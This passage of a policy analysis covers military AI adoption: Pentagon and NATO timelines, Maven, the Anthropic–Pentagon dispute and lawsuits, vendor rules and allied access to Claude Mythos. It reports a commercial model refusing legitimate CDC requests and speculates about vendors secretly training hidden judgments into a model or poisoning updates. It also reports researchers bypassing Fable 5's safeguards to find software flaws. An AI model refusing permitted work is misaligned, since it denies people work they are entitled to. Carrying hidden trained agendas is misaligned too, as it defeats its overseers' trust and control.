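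A vendor's first product has to pass security checks that its later models may not have to repeat in full, so this delay doesn't prove that the 30-day rule has failed. A fairer test would be how quickly each new Gemini model replaces the old one on GenAI.mil, but the Pentagon doesn't seem to publish the replacement dates. Replacing one vendor with another is also slow. After the contract dispute, the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's models from national security systems. More than six months later, about 90% of the classified work had moved to other vendors, Michael said (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

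The rule has little purpose for a ship detector, because ships look much the same on radar from one month to the next, and a new version helps the navy only if it finds more of them. Quick updates are more useful for a staff assistant, though each one requires another large round of tests. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the deadline can be self-defeating, because operators learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has documented, and then work around it.

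Limited computing power may also slow adoption. Cameron Stanley, the head of the Pentagon's AI office, said in September that the department didn't have the capacity to put AI into everything, and that its models should be "fit for purpose" in size and scope. The two example systems used earlier differ greatly in how much computing they need. Running a language model takes about two operations per parameter for each fragment of text, so an assistant with 400 billion parameters needs about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations to write 1,000 fragments, or a page or two. The ship detector needs 10¹¹ operations per image, so writing that page or two takes as much computing as processing about 8,000 radar images. The gap is narrower for the many large models that use only some of their parameters for each fragment. Stanley's warning is an argument for using narrow systems, or at least small models, wherever the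 task is known in advance.

Hegseth's waiver board, officially the Barrier Removal Board, is meant to deal with delays inside the department. It meets monthly under Michael and can escalate problems for an immediate decision. The obstacles Hegseth lists include testing, contracting, hiring and the "authorization to operate", the security approval that software needs before it can run on a military network. He also told offices to justify any refusal of a data request from the AI office within seven days.

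Kane and Chaudhry support much of this and write that removing the old barriers was overdue, but they object that the Pentagon hasn't built up the staff, testing facilities and legal capacity it now needs. The gap left by a waiver is also clearer for a narrow system than for a general-purpose one. If the board waives the storm test for a ship detector, its operators can learn not to rely on it in storms. A staff assistant has no complete list of tests, so its users can't easily work out what a waiver has left unchecked.

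### NATO's 24 months

The Rapid Adoption Action Plan, which the allies' leaders endorsed on 25 June 2025, sets a much longer limit. New products should "in general" be in service within 24 months. Market research should take about three months, and testing and integration about twelve. If these steps follow one another, about nine months remain for contracts and any other steps. The timetable can vary with the product and its maturity, and each government is responsible for carrying out the plan.

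NATO's 24-month limit starts when a country identifies a need, while Hegseth's 30-day limit starts when a company releases a model. NATO's timetable suits a ship detector, since the navy will still need to find ships two years later, but it doesn't suit a frontier model. If the vendor releases a new model every three months, the version a ministry picked at the start will be eight releases old by the end. The ministry would have to buy a service that includes updates, and apply the 24 months to the service rather than to any one model.

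NATO accepts more risk to move faster, but not as much as Hegseth does. Its plan refers to "acquisition and procedural risks", such as a contract with an unproven company or a product that fails in trials, and it keeps the six Principles of Responsible Use. Hegseth's memo also accepts "imperfect alignment", which may include errors by the AI.

It is too early to judge the plan, because even if a country identified a need on the day the leaders endorsed it, the 24 months would not end until June 2027. A NATO official called the target achievable, according to UK Defence Journal's *NATO says 24 month rapid tech adoption target is achievable*, and by July 2026 the alliance was piloting the test ranges and a catalogue of new products.

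NATO's digital plans barely distinguish general-purpose models from narrow systems. The Alliance Digital Strategy of January 2026 promotes AI in general. AFCEA's *NATO and EDA Eye 2030 Deadline for Cloud, AI and Emerging Technology* (2026) reports a more concrete goal, a shared cloud by 2030 that gives forces access to data wherever they need it. An alliance-wide staff assistant would depend on such a cloud more than a ship-detection system would, because the detection system can run on one ship's computer.

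One NATO project shows that a flexible technology can also enter service through a defined need. Large exercises require a long script of invented incidents for participants to respond to, such as a cyberattack or a missing patrol, and experts spend a great deal of time writing it. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *AI in Audacious Training* (2026) describes a plan to automate part of this work, presumably with language models. The Joint Warfare Centre in Norway took over the project in January 2026. The plan was to show a proof of concept at the July summit and test a first usable version in an October exercise.

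When a general-purpose model is used only to write incidents for military exercises, planners can judge it almost as they would a narrow system. They can count the hours it saves and the incidents they have to rewrite. Mistakes also do little damage, since an implausible incident spoils part of an exercise but harms nobody.

### Maven: both kinds in one purchase

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to find objects such as vehicles in drone video, a typical job for narrow AI. The Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir built, combines the output of such detectors with other intelligence and now includes language models. Harper reported that more than 100,000 people used it by September 2026. Pentagon leaders have ordered that the system become a formal programme, according to Vincent (2026) in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered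 rebrand*.

NATO bought its own version in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations. It said the purchase, which took six months from stated requirement to contract, was one of the fastest in its history. NATO can therefore move much faster than 24 months when an ally already uses the product. Its military headquarters has since set up a Task Force Maven, directed by Colonel Arnel David. The exercise planners in Norway are also using Maven to organise the data behind their scenarios.

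In such a system, the two kinds of AI can work on the same target. For example, a detector marks a spot in a satellite image as a missile launcher, with a confidence score of 0.7. The software links the spot to an intercepted radio message. A language model then writes a two-sentence summary for the commander and suggests how urgent the target is. If the summary leaves out the score, the commander won't know that the launcher is only probable. Testers who checked the detector and the language model separately could miss this error, because each program performed its own task acceptably.

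Kane and Chaudhry cite reports that US Central Command used Claude through Maven in 2026 to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its strikes on Iran. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. These figures are good evidence that Maven speeds up targeting, but they don't measure how many of the targets were correct, or how many a staff without language models would have found.

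### France and China

France has bought access to general-purpose models on terms that give it more control over the computers they run on. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with the French company Mistral AI. The agreement lets the services use Mistral's models on French infrastructure under the supervision of the ministry's AI agency. Staff can still find their own uses, as they can on GenAI.mil. The ministry can also decide when to install a new version, though if it waits, it may be using an older model than its allies.

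China's armed forces can download some of the country's best models, because DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the trained parameters of many of theirs. In October 2025 Reuters reported that it had seen a dozen tenders from that year in which Chinese military bodies mentioned DeepSeek's models, and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. An American official had told Reuters in June of more than 150 references to DeepSeek in procurement records, but that count also covered organisations linked to the Chinese defence industry.

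These notices are evidence that armed forces can acquire general-purpose models the way they typically acquire narrow systems. A unit issues a tender for a specific task, and a contractor adapts a free model to it. The notices are weaker evidence of what Chinese forces use, because a tender records only what a unit wanted. The contractor may have delivered late, badly or not at all. Public notices also leave out secret purchases, and a unit that downloads an open model itself may not need a tender.

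### What usage figures can and cannot measure

Hegseth ordered two sets of metrics for the Pentagon's AI projects. One tracks speed, including how quickly a project puts new software into service. The other tracks usage and "mission impact", and is to be the main basis for future funding decisions. The strategy therefore calls for measuring military benefit, but the results officials have announced are mostly counts of users and agents.

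The case for giving everyone access is that no central office knows what three million people do at work. A supply sergeant knows which form wastes an hour every morning and can now try to automate it without asking anyone to write a requirement. Most attempts will fail or save little, but each costs almost nothing. Kane and Chaudhry add the military argument that countries compete more through how widely their forces adopt a technology than through being first to field the most advanced system.

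Most of the benefit from agents may depend on whether the Pentagon can recognise the few excellent ones and spread their use, which a count of agents doesn't measure. Suppose one in 100 of the 100,000 agents is worth keeping, and each of these saves every member of a ten-person team an hour a week. Together they save 10,000 hours a week, equivalent to 250 full-time jobs in a workforce of three million. If instead a single agent saved an hour a week for each of the platform's 500,000 heaviest users, the saving would be equivalent to 12,500 full-time jobs, fifty times as much.

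Reported user counts are inconsistent. The Pentagon had about 80,000 users of generative AI at the start of Trump's second term, according to Mazol, and GenAI.mil had 1.2 million users by April 2026. In June, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) reported 1.5 million "daily" users. In September, Mazol said that 1.7 million people had ever used the platform and that about 500,000 seemed to use it nearly every day. The same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly figure higher than Mazol's total. These numbers can't all refer to the same thing. Mazol's are the most plausible because they separate people who tried the platform from those who rely on it, and they still show rapid growth.

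People may also use a tool because they have to. The Army, Navy, Marines, Air Force and Space Force have all made GenAI.mil their preferred AI platform. One official told Vincent that staff must run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. The official wants them to learn a new skill, but each run raises the usage figures whether or not it improves the work. Hegseth's funding rule also gives managers a reason to encourage use.

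Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home got as much done as four hours on government systems. The official could not build agents on GenAI.mil or connect the model to an inbox. This seems to contradict the figure of 100,000 agents, but the official probably meant agents that act across several programs. The time comparison is one person's estimate, but if it is even roughly right, a system can have many users and still help each of them only a little.

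A narrow system is easier to judge than a general-purpose one. The navy can count the ships its analysts find per hour, and the ships they miss, with and without the detector. To judge a staff assistant, a headquarters could time a task from the request to the corrected final version and count the remaining errors. It would have to do this for each common task and compare the results with those of a similar headquarters that has no assistant. The Pentagon gave up the easiest way to make this comparison on its unclassified network when it offered the platform to everyone at once.

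The Pentagon still plans to extend access to the models on the secret and top secret networks, which gives it another chance to compare the work of headquarters with and without them. It could give half of its headquarters access a few months before the rest. Outsiders might not see the results. The Pentagon's AI office, now called the Super Intelligence Office, has removed most details of its structure from its website, as Vincent reported in November, and spokespeople would not confirm who runs Maven.

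## Who controls a commercial model after the military adopts it

A private company makes some of the decisions about a general-purpose model that a military uses every day. The model can do far more than any specification lists, so the company may attach a *usage policy*, terms that limit what customers may do with it. The company also trains the model to refuse some requests and keeps replacing it with new versions. By contrast, a navy's ship detector needs no contract clause against spying on citizens, because it can only find ships. The company that makes the detector builds it to a specification and delivers it, and the navy can usually run it for years without the company's permission.

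Some narrow systems raise the same problem. A navy that subscribes to a satellite company's ship-detection service, instead of owning the software, can suddenly lose access.

### Five points of control

Vendors can train a model to refuse certain requests or add a separate filter that blocks them. Either way, the refusal happens during use, without any action by the company. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which has the fullest public account of these controls, records that Anthropic worked with the government to solve the problem. Military and intelligence users have separate models called Claude Gov. The commercial filter can block a request, but the Claude Gov filter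 only records a risk score, which Anthropic can't see.

The usage policy is a promise by the customer to limit how it uses the model. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy and couldn't read the Pentagon's prompts. If an officer made a prohibited request, the model might well comply, and Anthropic would learn of it only if someone disclosed it.

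Hosting determines who can switch a model off. If an assistant runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor can cut off access within seconds. Claude Gov instead runs on systems that belong to the Pentagon, its contractors or cloud companies. According to evidence the government did not dispute, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model there.

The vendor decides what goes into a new version of a model, and the customer decides whether to install it. A deployed Claude model doesn't change, so Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it. The Pentagon and the cloud companies then test the replacement before they approve it. Hegseth's goal of fielding new models within 30 days gives the customer less time to decide.

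A vendor can also withdraw by letting a contract lapse or refusing to supply the next version. A copy of the model already on military computers would keep working, though the military might lose the legal right to use it. The customer can withdraw too, as the Pentagon did in 2026.

### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

Anthropic's two limits caused little trouble at first. While they were in force, the Pentagon gave the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it also gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two limits.

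Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the company's case in emails to Under Secretary Emil Michael. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight autonomously, given what a mistake might lead to. The company also feared that Claude would collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and that AI had made things possible that existing law "was not written to address". Amodei wrote that the company based these limits on how the models behave and was not second-guessing how the department ran its operations. He also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor.

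Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

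Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving six months to those that needed time to replace it. Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

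Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo. He argued that a vendor that objects to lawful missions might disable or alter its model during one, and that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He also wrote that Anthropic had demanded a role in approving operations. He later said its leaders had stated at a December meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one operation. Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to that use.

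Thayer (2026) makes the Pentagon's case in more general terms in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. Thayer argues that a vendor creates "operational uncertainty" if it keeps control over lawful military uses of an AI system that missions depend on. Government lawyers argued, in a brief quoted by Law&Crime, that courts owe the Secretary the most deference when he predicts threats to national security.

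### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. One, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers similar acts by "any person", so it is easier to apply to an American company that has shown no wish to harm the country.

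In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. By then the government no longer argued that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation. It argued instead that the company might poison a future version, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin concluded that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violates the First Amendment. She also found its conduct hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

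Lin relied partly on the Pentagon's own testing of each new model, because the government offered no evidence that these tests would miss a hidden change. Ordinary tests can miss a poisoned model, but that concern applies to every vendor, including those that accept the Pentagon's terms.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled the other way. On 8 April it refused to suspend the exclusion. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with military purchasing during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth had stayed within his authority under the 2018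 act and the Constitution.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the majority gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that the petition's supporters include former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have answered by early December.

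For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of its contractors' work for it. Lin ruled against the designation under the other law, the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic, and the orders that led most of the civilian agencies in the case to drop Claude. Neither court has questioned the Pentagon's right to reject a vendor's terms. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court the government could simply decline to buy the model. The lawsuits are about the penalty for refusing a contract term, so they may not settle whether vendors should set such terms.

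### The new rules on vendors

Hegseth had already put his position into his January 2026 strategy, and Trump added further rules in NSPM-11 in June, while the lawsuits were under way. Each rule applies to different points of control:

| Rule | Point of control | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| "Any lawful use" (Hegseth) | Usage policy | Every Pentagon contract for AI services must permit all lawful uses |
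| Objectivity test (Hegseth) | Training | The Pentagon's AI office must set benchmarks for "model objectivity" and use them in choosing models |
| No-disable rule (NSPM-11) | Hosting, updates and withdrawal | No company or adversary may be able to block, degrade or, without government knowledge and approval, materially change an AI system that missions depend on |
| Termination (NSPM-11) | All five | Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the directive's policies, as far as the law permits |
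| Several vendors (NSPM-11) | Withdrawal | Agencies must update their buying procedures to bring in advanced models quickly from multiple vendors |

These rules also cover narrow systems, but most of them matter far more for general-purpose models. A ship detector's output contains no opinions, so a test of its objectivity would measure only its accuracy. Testing a staff assistant requires someone to decide which answers are objective. For example, an officer might ask for a strike plan, and the assistant might add that the strike would probably kill too many civilians to be legal. One tester might mark this as a correct statement of law, and another as the ideological "tuning" that the strategy forbids. A vendor that wants to pass will train its model towards the testers' view, so the objectivity rule gives the government some influence over training.

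The no-disable rule suits both general-purpose models and narrow systems. A navy could meet it for a ship detector by keeping a working copy on its own computers, with no licence key that expires. Evidence in Lin's court suggests that Claude Gov already meets most of the rule. It is less clear whether the rule prohibits a usage policy. A contract clause doesn't stop a model from working, but it could allow a vendor to sue to prevent a use. The "any lawful use" clause removes this doubt for the Pentagon. The doubt remains for intelligence agencies outside the Pentagon, such as the CIA, which are subject to NSPM-11 but not to Hegseth's memo.

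The White House extended the termination rule to subcontractors, so a vendor can't avoid it by selling through a larger contractor. The rule applies only to a repeated "pattern of conduct", so a single refusal might not trigger it. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year when national security requires them, such as for an urgent operation or a test, and must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days. An exception could let an agency keep using a model it can't yet replace.

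### Protection by numbers

A ministry that buys from several vendors depends less on any one of them. If each of three vendors has a one in ten chance of leaving in a given year, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all three leave is one in 1,000. But the chance that at least one leaves is 27%, so the ministry will have to move work between models more often than with a single vendor. It also has to test every model, so three assistants would require three times the 120,000 clean trials in the earlier example.

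Vendors' decisions may not be independent. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, and if their companies adopted Anthropic's limits, a ministry could lose several models for the same reason. Several vendors might also depend on the same cloud company.

Modular design, which Hegseth's strategy also favours, is meant to make models cheaper to replace. The ministry owns the surrounding software, such as the login system, the connection to its files and the logs, and changes only the model. This is nearly enough for a ship detector, since any replacement takes in an image and produces a list of positions. Language models are harder to replace because staff adapt their instructions and AI agents to the way one model responds, and another may respond differently to the same words. The Pentagon's move away from Claude was still unfinished after its 180-day deadline.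 The court cases may have caused some of the delay, but the delay suggests that having other vendors under contract doesn't make switching quick.

### Does a vendor's limit make a force safer?

Anthropic described its usage policy as covering uses for which Claude "has not been developed or is not ready". On this reading, the policy partly serves as a specification, like those written for narrow systems. The builder of a ship detector can state that it has tested the program in waves of up to four metres, and a vendor can similarly warn that its model is not reliable enough to choose targets alone. The warning deserves weight because the vendor has seen the model fail in ways that customers haven't, and because the Pentagon's own test manual still excludes generative AI.

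But a builder can warn about a system's limits without forbidding its use beyond them. The navy may use its detector in six-metre waves if the alternative is to sail without one, and the captain knows more about that choice than the builder does. Similarly, an AI vendor could publish its test results and refuse to guarantee the model for certain uses, while the customer decides whether to accept the risk. This would address the technical half of Anthropic's case, but not its objection to mass surveillance, which the company holds is wrong however well the model does it.

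How a vendor's limit affects reliability depends on its form. Planners can read a written ban in advance and choose another tool. A refusal trained into the model is worse because it can surprise an officer during an operation and may block requests the vendor meant to allow. A rule that requires a phone call to the company is hardly workable when missiles are minutes away, so Michael's objection to it is strong if his account of the December meeting is right. Anthropic's two bans were written, and the court record contains no case in which they stopped a military operation.

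Removing written limits may also leave the Pentagon more vulnerable to hidden ones. By the government's argument, a vendor could secretly train its "moral and policy judgments" into a model regardless of the contract. A vendor that has to give up its written limits has more reason to do this than one that can state its objections openly. Nothing in the public record suggests any vendor has done so.

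### When the law is silent

An "any lawful use" clause works well where the law is clear. Humanitarian law forbids attacks on civilians, so a vendor's ban on such attacks would add little. But American law doesn't generally prohibit autonomous weapons. The main limit on them is Directive 3000.09, whose reviews the Defense Department can waive or rewrite. The department can therefore widen what the clause permits without asking the vendor or Congress.

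Surveillance law has another gap because a shortage of analysts used to protect most people, so legislatures didn't have to write that protection into law. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it obtained commercially available phone location data, some of it from phones in the United States, and that it didn't think this required a warrant. Its staff had received permission to search the American data only five times in two and a half years. If an analyst needed two hours to reconstruct one person's month by hand, doing so for a million people would take about 1,100 analysts a year. If a language model needed one minute per person, 500 copies could finish in about 33 hours.

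This example supports Anthropic's claim that the law is out of date, but it does not necessarily show that Anthropic should fill the gap. Voters cannot remove the head of an AI company, and the company can change its policy at any time. Its ban also applies only to its own models, and vendors that accepted the Pentagon's terms now supply GenAI.mil. Trump objected that such decisions belong to the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints. But the executive would then interpret the limits on its own conduct, and NSPM-11 gives outsiders no right to go to court to enforce its ban on unlawful surveillance.

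Nguyen thinks the no-disable rule settles who controls a deployed system but not who decides what it may do: the company, the executive, the courts or Congress. He wants Congress to decide, and to use the annual defence and intelligence bills to enact the directive's main safeguards, including the surveillance ban, the revised weapons rules and money for independent evaluation. Horowitz supports the directive's emphasis on commanders' accountability, which he says experts in both parties have long favoured. But he has doubts about enforcement, because such a system works only if the people in charge respect institutional checks, and he questions whether this White House does. He also asks what the United States gains by depriving itself of one of the world's leading AI companies.

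In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objects that Trump's NSPM-11 has no equivalent to the framework that came with Biden's NSM-25. That framework prohibited some uses of AI and set minimum safeguards for others. EPIC also criticises NSPM-11 for referring to the privacy of "American citizens", since constitutional protections extend to noncitizens in the country. NSPM-11 does order a separate policy on how agencies govern AI in national security systems, which could restore some prohibitions, but a later administration could remove them as easily as Trump removed Biden's.

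A statute would last longer, and Hegseth's waiver board couldn't set it aside. It would also change every "any lawful use" contract at once, without negotiation, because a use that Congress forbids is no longer lawful. The Senate committee that approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in the summer was trying to write such a statute.

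## Interoperability and unequal access among allies

The 2024 strategy commits the alliance to "growing interoperability between all AI systems", but NATO does not specify what two AI systems should be able to do together. Before a commander can combine the output of two countries' systems, they have to match at five layers:

| Layer | What has to match | What NATO's public standards and rules cover |
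|---|---|---|
| Network | Secure connections between national systems | Covered by Federated Mission Networking |
| Data format | Message fields, labels and security markings | Largely covered |
| Model output | The meaning of a category, a score or a written judgement | No AI standard |
| Testing evidence | Test results that one ally will accept from another | Stated goals only |
| Rules on use | What each country lets its forces do with the output | Six shared principles, under national law |

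Federated Mission Networking (FMN) is the framework through which countries connect their own military networks for an operation. In its Alliance Digital Strategy of January 2026, NATO advises national governments to follow the strategy's principles, but requires them to do so when they join a federated network for political and military consultation or for a NATO-led operation. Under a separate rule, forces that governments assign to NATO's top commander in Europe or expect to contribute to NATO's defence plans must have digital systems that meet the agreed FMN specifications on the FMN timetable.

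One of the principles that become mandatory calls for wide use of AI in NATO's digital services, "with consideration for" the six Principles of Responsible Use. This is about as close as NATO comes to binding national forces to these six, but a duty to consider them is weak, and a national targeting tool may not count as a NATO service.

The strategy also requires standard data labels, access controls and metadata (information about the data, such as who collected it and when). A common format lets each country translate only between its own format and the common one. Without it, 32 countries could need 496 separate translators, one for each pair.

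### Two ship detectors and two staff assistants

Suppose Norway and Greece each run their own ship detector over the same stretch of sea. The Norwegian program sends a class ("warship"), a position and a confidence score of 0.8. The Greek program sends the same position and score, but gives the class as "patrol vessel". Software can plot both detections on one map immediately, and a shared list of classes would settle whether an armed coastguard ship counts as a warship.

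The scores need more work. On a common set of test images, perhaps 80 of every 100 spots that the Norwegian detector scores at 0.8 are ships, compared with only 60 for the Greek detector. A standard could require each country to measure this rate and convert its scores, so that the Greek 0.8 becomes 0.6. The same score would then mean roughly the same thing in both countries' messages, as long as conditions at sea resemble those in the test images.

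A short, fixed message also discards information. *NATO’s digital arsenal*, a paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, explains that Link 16, NATO's secure data-sharing standard, carries processed targets, not raw radar echoes. Each ship or air-defence battery first decides which echoes are real targets and drops the rest as clutter. Engineers designed Link 16 this way because the raw data would have overwhelmed the computers of the 1990s.

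Allies that don't pool raw data can miss a ship that their combined data would show to be probable. Suppose one in ten weak echoes in an area comes from a ship, so the odds are 1 to 9. If a radar is three times as likely to pick up such an echo from a ship as from clutter, one detection raises the odds to 3 to 9, or a 25% chance. Three countries that each calculate a 25% chance might all discard the echo. If their radars err independently and they pool the raw data, the odds become 27 to 9, or a 75% chance.

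Suppose two headquarters give their AI assistants the same ten intelligence reports about an enemy port. One assistant writes that the fleet will probably sail within two days, and the other that the reports contain no firm sign of departure. Both texts reach the commander correctly formatted and with the right security markings, but they share no measure of confidence. Each assistant will give a percentage if the commander asks, but the figure means little until testers have compared many of the model's earlier forecasts with what happened, and fleets leave port too rarely to provide thousands of test cases.

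Allies that buy from the same vendor can still get different answers from their AI assistants. The Pentagon aims to install new models within 30 days, and an ally might take six months, so the two assistants could be running different versions. Even the same version can give contradictory answers, as the models in Jensen's nuclear benchmark did when the researchers repeated a question.

A standard could still help by requiring every AI-written assessment to list the model's name and version, the instruction it received, the documents it used and a reference for each claim. It could give words such as "likely" a fixed range of probabilities, as intelligence agencies already do for human analysts. It could also supply a common set of test questions, so that allies with 20 model versions in service would need 20 sets of results instead of 190 pairwise comparisons.

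The commander could not tell from any of this which assistant is right about the fleet. The list of documents might show that one assistant never received the report on fuel deliveries. If both had every document, someone would have to read the ten reports to find out which is right.

### General Lynch's warning

In May 2026, Major General Paul Lynch, NATO's senior intelligence policy officer, raised the same problem with an example about narrow systems. According to Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel*, he described two allies that each train a "national AI model" on their own satellite images, with their own labelling conventions and priorities. The two countries send a NATO commander contradictory reports. Lynch asked which report the commander should use, and with what confidence.

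Lynch wants agreed standards for how countries train and document their models, how they attribute AI-generated intelligence, and how much confidence they need to act on it in a given context. He expects that within three years NATO will either have written such rules or have fallen behind the technology. The alliance starts from a weak position because it has 32 national classification systems and takes in commercial satellite data mostly "through exceptions and workarounds".

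He also said, as an official in charge of policy might be expected to, that an advantage in intelligence comes mainly from governance and not necessarily from more capability. The two ship detectors support his view, because making the Norwegian program more accurate would not help anyone interpret the Greek program's 0.8.

His remedies suit narrow systems better than general-purpose ones. A navy that trained its own detector can document the training images, but an army that rents a language model usually can't document the model's training data. Attribution works for both kinds of system, but a confidence threshold works for the staff assistant only on tasks whose answers testers can mark right or wrong, such as finding a date in a contract.

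The last two layers depend on governments trusting each other. To rely on a Norwegian test, Greece would have to know which images Norway used, and some of them may be secret. Test results for a staff assistant also stop applying when a new model replaces the one tested. Rules on use may differ too, with one ally requiring a person to examine every target while another accepts a quick confirmation on a screen. A message can carry a tag stating that a person approved the target, but the two governments may still disagree on what approval involves.

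### Washington and access to Claude Mythos

Allies also differ in which models they can get. Many countries have companies or laboratories that can train a ship detector, but frontier models come mainly from the United States, whose government can restrict their export.

The main dispute in 2026 was over Claude Mythos, a series of Anthropic models that are exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. A military can use that skill to repair its own networks or break into an enemy's. In April, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to a preview version through Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) reported that these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The company then extended access to about 150 more organisations, after several weeks of work with the US government and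 other groups.

European governments wanted access to Mythos too. Drawing on reporting by Politico, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that only a few countries, including Britain, were at first allowed to evaluate the model. EU institutions openly demanded access. Meanwhile, the NSA and other American agencies were testing Mythos for both cyber defence and espionage.

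On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners and Fable 5, the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, to the public. Three days later the US government imposed export controls on both, after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred foreign nationals inside and outside the United States from using the models, and that the company shut off access for everyone because it couldn't reliably check nationality in real time.

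CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026) reported that on 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners". Anthropic said these were American organisations. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. A headquarters that had already moved its staff assistant to Fable 5 would have lost it for 19 days. Anthropic was still working with the government on access to Mythos 5 for international partners.

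Michael Aaron Cody argues in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. Anthropic's own tests support this for the flaws described in the Amazon report, which several weaker models also found, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. But the argument doesn't extend to Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. If a model has a real lead, foreign allies have no equal substitute, so Washington could sustain a restriction for longer.

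### What the Ankara summit agreed

The allies' leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after the controls ended. NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026) has one sentence on the subject: "We are developing an interoperable transatlantic warfighting cloud and adopting powerful AI models." It does not mention who may use those models or on what terms. NATO (2026) leaves both the cloud and the models out of its list of the summit's main announcements.

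The declaration applies "interoperable" only to the cloud, although ECFR reads it as a pledge to make drones, the cloud and AI models all interoperable. It also describes the allies as "developing" a cloud but "adopting" models, which suggests that they expect somebody else to build the models. NATO's 2024 strategy has the same gap on models. Paragraph 19 refers to helping allies "safeguard access to vital components", which might include a frontier model but more naturally refers to parts such as chips.

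NATO leaders may not return to the question soon. The Atlantic Council's *Eleven takeaways from the NATO Summit in Ankara* (2026) notes that they did not commit to a summit in 2027.

### Changes since the summit

Access widened over the summer and autumn, with one reversal. On 21 August Anthropic added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, its cyber defence product, and outlined a larger programme for verifying users, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access by 10 September. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) noted that this was three months after the first selected partners got it. An EU spokesman told AFP that ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency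 tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

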